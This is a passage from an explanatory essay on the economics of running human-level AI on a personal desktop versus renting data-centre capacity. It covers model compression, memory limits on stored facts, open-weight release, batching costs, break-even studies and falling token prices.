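Without any improvement in software, the buyer would need 67 times as much memory for the same money. At the rate memory per dollar improves for data-centre GPUs, that would take about 48 years. Even the slowest estimate of software progress in the table is ten times faster than that, so the timing depends heavily on whether models can keep shrinking.

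Models can't keep shrinking at the densing law's rate for long. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would shrink in ten years to about 50 parameters, too few to hold a conversation. *Densing Law of LLMs* notes that the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models. The trend also covers only a few years, in which developers moved from wasteful designs to careful ones, and it doesn't show where the lower limit is.

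### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe who benefits when AI becomes more efficient. They write a model's performance as

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on computing, f_h turns dollars into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

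Either improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can afford it (the access effect). It also lets the same budget buy higher performance (the performance effect). For example, a large developer might be the first to reach some capability. Later a medium-sized company can afford to train a model with the same capability, and eventually an individual can too. By then the large developer has moved further ahead. The cost of training an image recognition program to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

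If human-level AI is a fixed threshold, the access effect supports the optimists, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling whatever the largest developers do. The performance effect means that the best AI will still run on the largest clusters, as the sceptics expect. How much that matters to a desktop owner depends on the work. Pilz and colleagues note that programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly worth having. Similarly, if a desktop AI did someone's bookkeeping without mistakes, a better AI would add little. In trading or litigation, where one side gains by beating the other, an opponent with a slightly better AI could make the desktop's AI much less valuable.

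Pilz and colleagues' model is about training, which a desktop owner doesn't have to do. Its basic form assumes that each developer can use only the capabilities it trained itself. They then drop this assumption and discuss developers who publish their parameters, which lets everyone else skip the cost of training.

### What a small model can't remember

A model that stores many facts may have a minimum size. Li, of the company Pine AI, argues that skills can be compressed but arbitrary facts can't. A model can work out the answer to a sum, but it has to store the year in which a particular museum opened. If 500 years are equally plausible, that takes about 9 bits.

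Li wrote 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to the work of little-cited computer scientists, and removed 89 that were ambiguous. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token.

Li then checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. If the densing law applied to facts, scores should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

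The paper is a single-author preprint, and its selection of questions favours its conclusion. Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which makes the link between size and score look tighter than it is. But this doesn't obviously explain why newer models do no better than older ones of the same size.

A second study found a similar link between a model's size and how much it remembers. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and had the right details. In three of the four model families they examined closely, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tenfold increase in the number of publications on a topic raised it by only about 0.08. At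 the rate found for parameters, shrinking a model from 405 billion parameters to 15 billion would lower its score by about 0.3, with the largest losses on topics it knew fairly well.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such losses. A model with B bits to store M unrelated facts, each with K possible values, must get some wrong whenever B ÷ M is less than log₂K, even if every fact was in its training data. The result doesn't apply to facts that follow a pattern, since a model can store the pattern instead.

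This limit matters more for matching the best models than for reaching human level. A competent person doesn't know when most museums opened, but can look it up. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which models needed to look up documents to answer questions about obscure subjects reliably. A desktop can keep a large library on its drive, but the model would still need to know enough to search for the right thing and recognise a bad answer.

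One person's knowledge may not take much room either. The low estimate for what a brain has learned was 100 billion bits. A language model that stores 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter would need 28 to 50 billion parameters to hold that much. At 4 bits each, those parameters would take 14 to 25 GB, which is too much for a 12 GB card but fits in 32 GB of ordinary PC memory. The model would need more parameters for its skills, and the brain estimate could easily be far too low.

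### Whether small models can do long tasks

A small difference in reliability can become a large one over a long task. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the work, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, it finishes a 100-step task 90% of the time. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 98%, 13%. These three agents would score almost the same on a benchmark of short questions. Real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, so the differences are probably smaller in practice, but a model that is worse at individual steps may also be worse at finding its mistakes.

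The evidence on this is much weaker than the evidence on facts. Osman says GLM-4.5 and its smaller version, GLM-4.5 Air, were the first local models to be useful in coding tools such as Claude Code. His setup for Air needed four RTX 3090s or one costly workstation card. He says newer, more capable models do such work on a single consumer card, and that his eight RTX 3090s could run about 15 agents at once with a 27-billion-parameter model. He gives no success rates, so it isn't clear how long or difficult a task these agents can finish.

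The open models with the best reputation for such work are very large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. It adds that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it had done very well on benchmarks. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 GB, more than 40 times the memory of an RTX 5090.

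Long tasks may not need so many parameters. Developers usually build a large model first and shrink it later, and the first useful open agents are only about a year old. But Epoch AI measured the lag of 6 to 12 months on exams and short conversations, so it may not apply to work that lasts days.

### Whether anyone will publish the parameters

A desktop can run a model only if its owner can get the model's parameters. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier measurement put the lag at three months, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap widened slightly after October 2025.

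These figures are for open models of any size, most of which need far more memory than a desktop has. They also reflect developers' past choices, and developers could choose differently when the models become more valuable or more dangerous.

Money is one reason to keep parameters private. A company can charge for each use of a model that runs on its own servers, but Pilz and colleagues point out that it gives up future fees once it publishes the model. Competitors could also study or modify a published model. MIRI's post mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. A developer worried about rivals distilling its model could also restrict who uses it.

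Safety is another reason. On its own servers, a developer can block harmful requests and add new safeguards when someone gets around the old ones. It can't do this for copies on other people's machines. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to appear first in the largest developers' models, and they suggest that governments may have to limit the spread of some of these capabilities. A system that could do nearly all of a competent person's intellectual work might well have them.

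Osman worries about who will pay for open models. He wants companies to buy their own hardware instead of cloud subscriptions, and argues that this demand would give developers a reason to keep publishing open models.

The access effect makes it harder for developers to keep human-level AI off desktops permanently. As training gets cheaper, more companies, universities and governments will be able to build such a system, and they won't all have the same reasons to keep it private. Someone could also steal the parameters. Because nobody can recall the copies once they are released, one release would be enough.

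## Owning a desktop or renting a share of a data centre

Even if someone publishes a human-level model small enough for a desktop, many people may prefer to rent access to it. A company that runs the model for thousands of customers can keep its machines busy and spread their cost across those customers. Renting also weakens the sceptics' argument, because the owner of a cluster that will never sell for $1,000 can still make money by charging each customer a few dollars an hour.

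### How one machine serves many people

Sharing saves money because a chip spends most of its time reading the model's parameters from memory, and it can use each parameter for many people's text once it has read it. An H100 running the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter has to read 16 GB to produce one token for one user. The reading takes about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about a sixtieth of a millisecond.

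Now suppose 64 people are using the model. The server takes the latest token from each of their conversations and loads the first block of parameters. It uses that block in the calculations for all 64 tokens, then loads the next block. When it has gone through the whole model, each person has a new token. People don't have to start together, since the server can add a new request to the batch whenever another finishes.

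The parameters still take 5 milliseconds to read, and the arithmetic for 64 tokens takes about 1 millisecond. The server also has to read the intermediate results for each conversation, which users can't share. At 2,000 tokens per conversation, the results for all 64 conversations come to about 16 GB, which takes another 5 milliseconds to read. With the delays Chen measured on this chip, a pass might take 20 milliseconds in total. Each person would then get 50 tokens a second, compared with about 80 for a lone user, and the chip would produce 3,200.

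Long conversations limit the size of the batch. If each of the 64 people had a conversation of 8,192 tokens, their intermediate results would take up 64 GB. Together with the parameters, they would fill all 80 GB of the H100's memory.

Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches because different tokens use different experts. Mistral Large 4 uses four of its 128 experts for each token. If the experts were chosen at random, 64 tokens would use about 111 of them. The server would have to read about 18 times as many parameters for 64 users as for one, so each user's share of the reading would fall only 3.6-fold. With 1,000 users it would fall about 50-fold. A company with many customers can therefore run such a model far more cheaply per user than a small office can.

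### What a million tokens cost

The cost of running a model on a given machine is

cost per million tokens = (hardware price ÷ hours of use + electricity per hour) ÷ millions of tokens per hour

Suppose a $1,000 desktop lasts three years, uses 300 watts when switched on, and runs a 4-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter model at 50 tokens a second. Suppose also that electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

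The shared machine is one H100 with its part of the server. It costs $43,750, an eighth of the $350,000 DeepSeek server. It serves 64 people at 50 tokens a second each and also lasts three years. Suppose it is busy 70% of the time and its owner pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Including cooling, it uses 1.5 kilowatts day and night.

| Machine | Hardware, per million tokens | Electricity, per million tokens | Total |
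|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, one hour a day | $5.07 | $0.25 | $5.32 |
| Desktop, eight hours a day | $0.63 | $0.25 | $0.88 |
| Desktop, day and night | $0.21 | $0.25 | $0.46 |
| Shared H100 | $0.21 | $0.01 | $0.22 |

If the desktop is used one hour a day, each token it produces costs 24 times as much as one from the shared H100. The H100 figure excludes staff, the building and profit. If including them tripled that figure, a token from the desktop would still cost eight times as much.

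Most of the difference comes from idle time. If the desktop ran day and night, its hardware would cost about as much per token as the H100's, even without batching, because home hardware is so much cheaper. Its electricity would still cost far more, because the desktop uses about nine times as much energy per token and its owner pays a higher rate. Over three years of continuous use, the electricity would cost about $1,200, more than the computer.

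Someone who already owns a suitable computer, bought for games or work, pays only for electricity, which costs $0.25 per million tokens. That is about the same as the full cost of the shared H100. Cheaper hardware can't bring the desktop's cost below $0.25 unless it also uses less power.

A desktop used for one hour a day costs its owner only about 92 cents a day more than a share of the H100 would. Plenty of people would pay that for a private machine.

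For a large model, the extra cost is prohibitive. Four B300s, which can run Large 4, cost about $220,000. If one person uses them for an hour a day over three years, that is about $200 an hour, compared with about $1.30 an hour for a sixteenth of the busy DeepSeek server.

### Studies of local and data-centre AI

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested how much everyday AI use could move to people's own machines. They gave about a million questions to more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token. About half the questions were real messages to ChatGPT, most of the others were reasoning problems, and the rest came from two difficult exams. For the chat messages, an AI judge decided whether the small model's answer was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model.

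On 88.7% of the questions, at least one of the small models succeeded. To match that figure, a user would have to know in advance which model to choose for each question. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on about 71%, up from 23% for the best local model of 2023, but it needs far more memory than an ordinary desktop has. Each question in the main test needed only one reply, so the results may not apply to longer work.

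The researchers also measured accuracy per watt, the share of questions answered correctly divided by the power the processor used. With one question at a time, NVIDIA's B200 scored 1.4 times as high as Apple's M4 Max, a chip for personal computers. Its accuracy per unit of energy was 1.6 to 2.3 times as high, because it also finished sooner. Data-centre chips got 11 to 20 times as much done with the same energy when they batched 64 questions together instead of handling one at a time. If the two advantages multiply, a busy data-centre chip is roughly 18 to 46 times as energy-efficient as an M4 Max with a single user.

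Saad-Falcon and colleagues nevertheless found that moving work to personal computers could save money. They simulated a day with 80.2 million questions. In one version, Qwen3-235B answered all of them on H200s, in batches of 16. In another, a program sent questions to a small model on an M4 Max when it judged that the model could answer them. When the program judged correctly 80% of the time, energy use fell by 64% and cost by 59%.

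These savings come mainly from using smaller models, as the researchers point out. A data centre could run the same models in batches and probably save even more. The simulation is a good argument for using small models for easy questions, but a weaker argument for owning a desktop.

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculated how soon a company recovers the price of its own hardware:

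months to break even = hardware price ÷ (monthly bill for the service − monthly electricity)

In one example, a company runs Qwen3-30B, a small open model, on a $2,000 RTX 5090 during working hours. At 180 tokens a second, the card handles 114 million tokens a month and uses about $15 of electricity. The same number of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5 would cost about $808, so the company recovers the price of the card in two and a half months.

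That result depends on heavy use of the card. At one hour of use a day, breaking even would take 15 months, or four years at the card's November 2026 price of $6,599. The example also compares a small model, Qwen3-30B, with a much stronger one, GPT-5. Qwen3-30B answered 71% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, while GPT-5 answered 85%.

A fairer test would compare the desktop with renting the same model. If a data centre offered Qwen3-30B at $0.50 per million tokens, the $2,000 card would take four years to pay for itself if used during working hours. At one hour a day it would take 23 years, far longer than the card is likely to last.

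Some of the study's speeds are also too high for a single user. It gives 200 tokens a second for EXAONE 4.0 32B, a 32 GB model that uses all its parameters for every token. An RTX 5090 can read 32 GB only about 56 times a second, so it would have to serve several users at once to reach that speed. But the model would fill the card's 32 GB of memory, leaving no room for those users' conversations.

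Larger models take much longer to pay off. Pan and colleagues estimate that a company would need $240,000 of GPUs to run Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, and would take almost six years to break even compared with paying for GPT-5.

### Reasons to own a machine anyway

Privacy is probably the best reason to pay more for a desktop. A doctor who owns one can use an AI on patients' records without sending the records to another company. Pan and colleagues note that privacy concerns have slowed the use of language models in finance, and that large organisations may care more about privacy and independence from a supplier than about cost.

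An owner also controls which model the machine runs. A company that offers AI as a service can change a model, withdraw it or refuse certain requests. Someone who has checked that a model does their bookkeeping correctly can keep using that version on their own computer.

A desktop works without an internet connection and doesn't slow down when many other people are using AI. It isn't necessarily more reliable, because a data centre can move its customers to another machine when one fails, while a desktop owner has to wait for a repair.

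Many AI services limit usage or charge for every token. A desktop owner can leave an agent running overnight, and in eight hours it produces about 1.4 million tokens and uses 36 cents of electricity. That suits people who want to experiment or let an AI make many attempts at a problem.

Owning also protects people from price increases. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) warns that AI companies may charge prices far from their costs, because they subsidise their services or set prices for strategic reasons. Customers who depend on a service that loses money could later have to pay much more.

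People can also combine owning and renting. Pan and colleagues suggest that companies keep sensitive work on their own machines and rent extra capacity when they are busy. A household could similarly use a small private model for most things and rent a larger one for difficult work.

### How fast AI services get cheaper

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's price per million input tokens fell from $60 for GPT-3 in 2020 to $1 for GPT-5.6 Luna, its budget model, in July 2026. Luna cost a fifth as much as GPT-5.5, the company's flagship eleven weeks earlier, and beat it on 9 of 23 benchmarks.

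But the price of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. According to *Exstill* (2026), GLM-5.3 uses about 50,000 output tokens per coding task at its "high" effort setting, where it scores 31.4%, and 75,000 at its maximum, where it scores 34.5%. At the $6 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for Luna's output, those tokens would cost $0.30 and $0.45. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more to use, as *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) notes.

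*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying its price per token by the number of tokens it used. Among models that gave the best value when they came out, the cost of reaching a given score in science, mathematics or programming fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Across all models, it fell about half as fast.

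Epoch AI found an even faster fall. Roodman (2026) reports in *The plunging price of thought* that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives an example from the report. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on a science exam, and about 18 months later Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

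The fall in costs has been slowing. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper report on the study, costs fell 66% a quarter at first but only 32% a quarter after two years. The annual rate of decline therefore went from about 75-fold to slightly less than fivefold. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that benchmark questions don't cover everything people use AI for.

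Zhu studied the whole market, not just the cheapest models, using 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and a scale of ability based on benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given level of ability fell about 40% a year, though the true figure could be from 10% to 59%. Companies cut the prices of existing models by only 7% a year. The rest of the fall came from new models that were more capable but cost about the same, and it stopped in the first seven months of 2026.

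By this method, the price of a finished task may not have fallen. Zhu's three estimates ranged from an annual fall of 38% to an annual rise of 120%, and none was clearly different from no change. The data were poor because they included only one count of each model's tokens, from the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to use for all earlier months. An August version of the paper reported a result for finished tasks, but Zhu withdrew it in November.

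*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test on analog circuits, shows how both kinds of result can be right. On questions that both older and newer models answered perfectly, the typical cost of a perfect answer fell only from $0.052 to $0.039. For any one question the cost rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. Yet the cost of reaching a given score on the whole test fell sharply.

For someone who needs a fixed level of ability and can switch models freely, the lowest cost of reaching that level matters more than the market average. The evidence that this cost has fallen is strong for exam questions but much weaker for long pieces of work.

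Falling prices also make it harder for an owner to recover the cost of a machine. At $0.50 per million tokens, the company that uses 114 million tokens a month would pay $57 a month to rent its small model. If that price fell fivefold every year, all its future rent would total only about $425, so buying the $2,000 card would never pay off. The owner could also download better models, but would already have paid for the hardware.

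### Whether $1,000 or $1 million is cheap enough

Moravec thought a human-level machine had to cost about $1,000 before anyone would use it for ordinary work, because more expensive ones would be needed for science. Grace thought $1 million was cheap enough, since a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker who costs about $50 an hour should be worth around that much. To save $1 million, the computer has to run for 20,000 hours, or about 128 hours a week. At 40 hours a week it would save $312,000, which is still 312 times Moravec's price. Grace's figure for a $1,000 machine is $0.16 an hour, and electricity would raise it to about $0.21 if the machine uses 300 watts.

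Grace's standard is the better guide to when AI could begin to replace paid work. Once a manufacturer can supply as many machines as customers want at $300,000 each, an employer only has to ask whether one will save more than it costs. Moravec had a point while such machines were scarce, because using one for office work meant taking it away from science. A chip shortage like the one in 2026 could still delay the replacement of paid work by raising prices.

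Her calculation is less reliable once many employers have bought machines. If AI does more of a job, the wage for that job may fall, which would make the machine worth less. A machine that replaces a $10-an-hour worker is also worth only a fifth as much as one that replaces a $50-an-hour worker, so the price would have to keep falling for machines to spread to lower-paid work. Moravec's $1,000 may be closer to the price at which AI is worth using for almost any job than to the price at which it first becomes worth using.

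AI could therefore replace a lot of paid work long before it can run on a $1,000 desktop. If its price fell as fast as the price of arithmetic has, a human-level machine that costs between $300,000 and $1 million would take another 14 to 25 years to reach $1,000. Better software could shorten that time, and slow progress in memory could lengthen it.

Employers can pay for a model by the token instead of buying the machine. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 an hour, which would cost $5.40 at the $30 per million that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5's output. Reading costs extra, and may cost more than writing for an agent that often rereads long documents. But even several times $5.40 would be less than $50 an hour.

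The first AI able to do a difficult job may cost much more than that, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes a hypothetical AI that can do a complex programming task at a cost of $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same task would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

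The main obstacle so far has been ability rather than price. In 2015 Grace calculated that hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power cost about $3 an hour, but no program could use it to do a person's job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.
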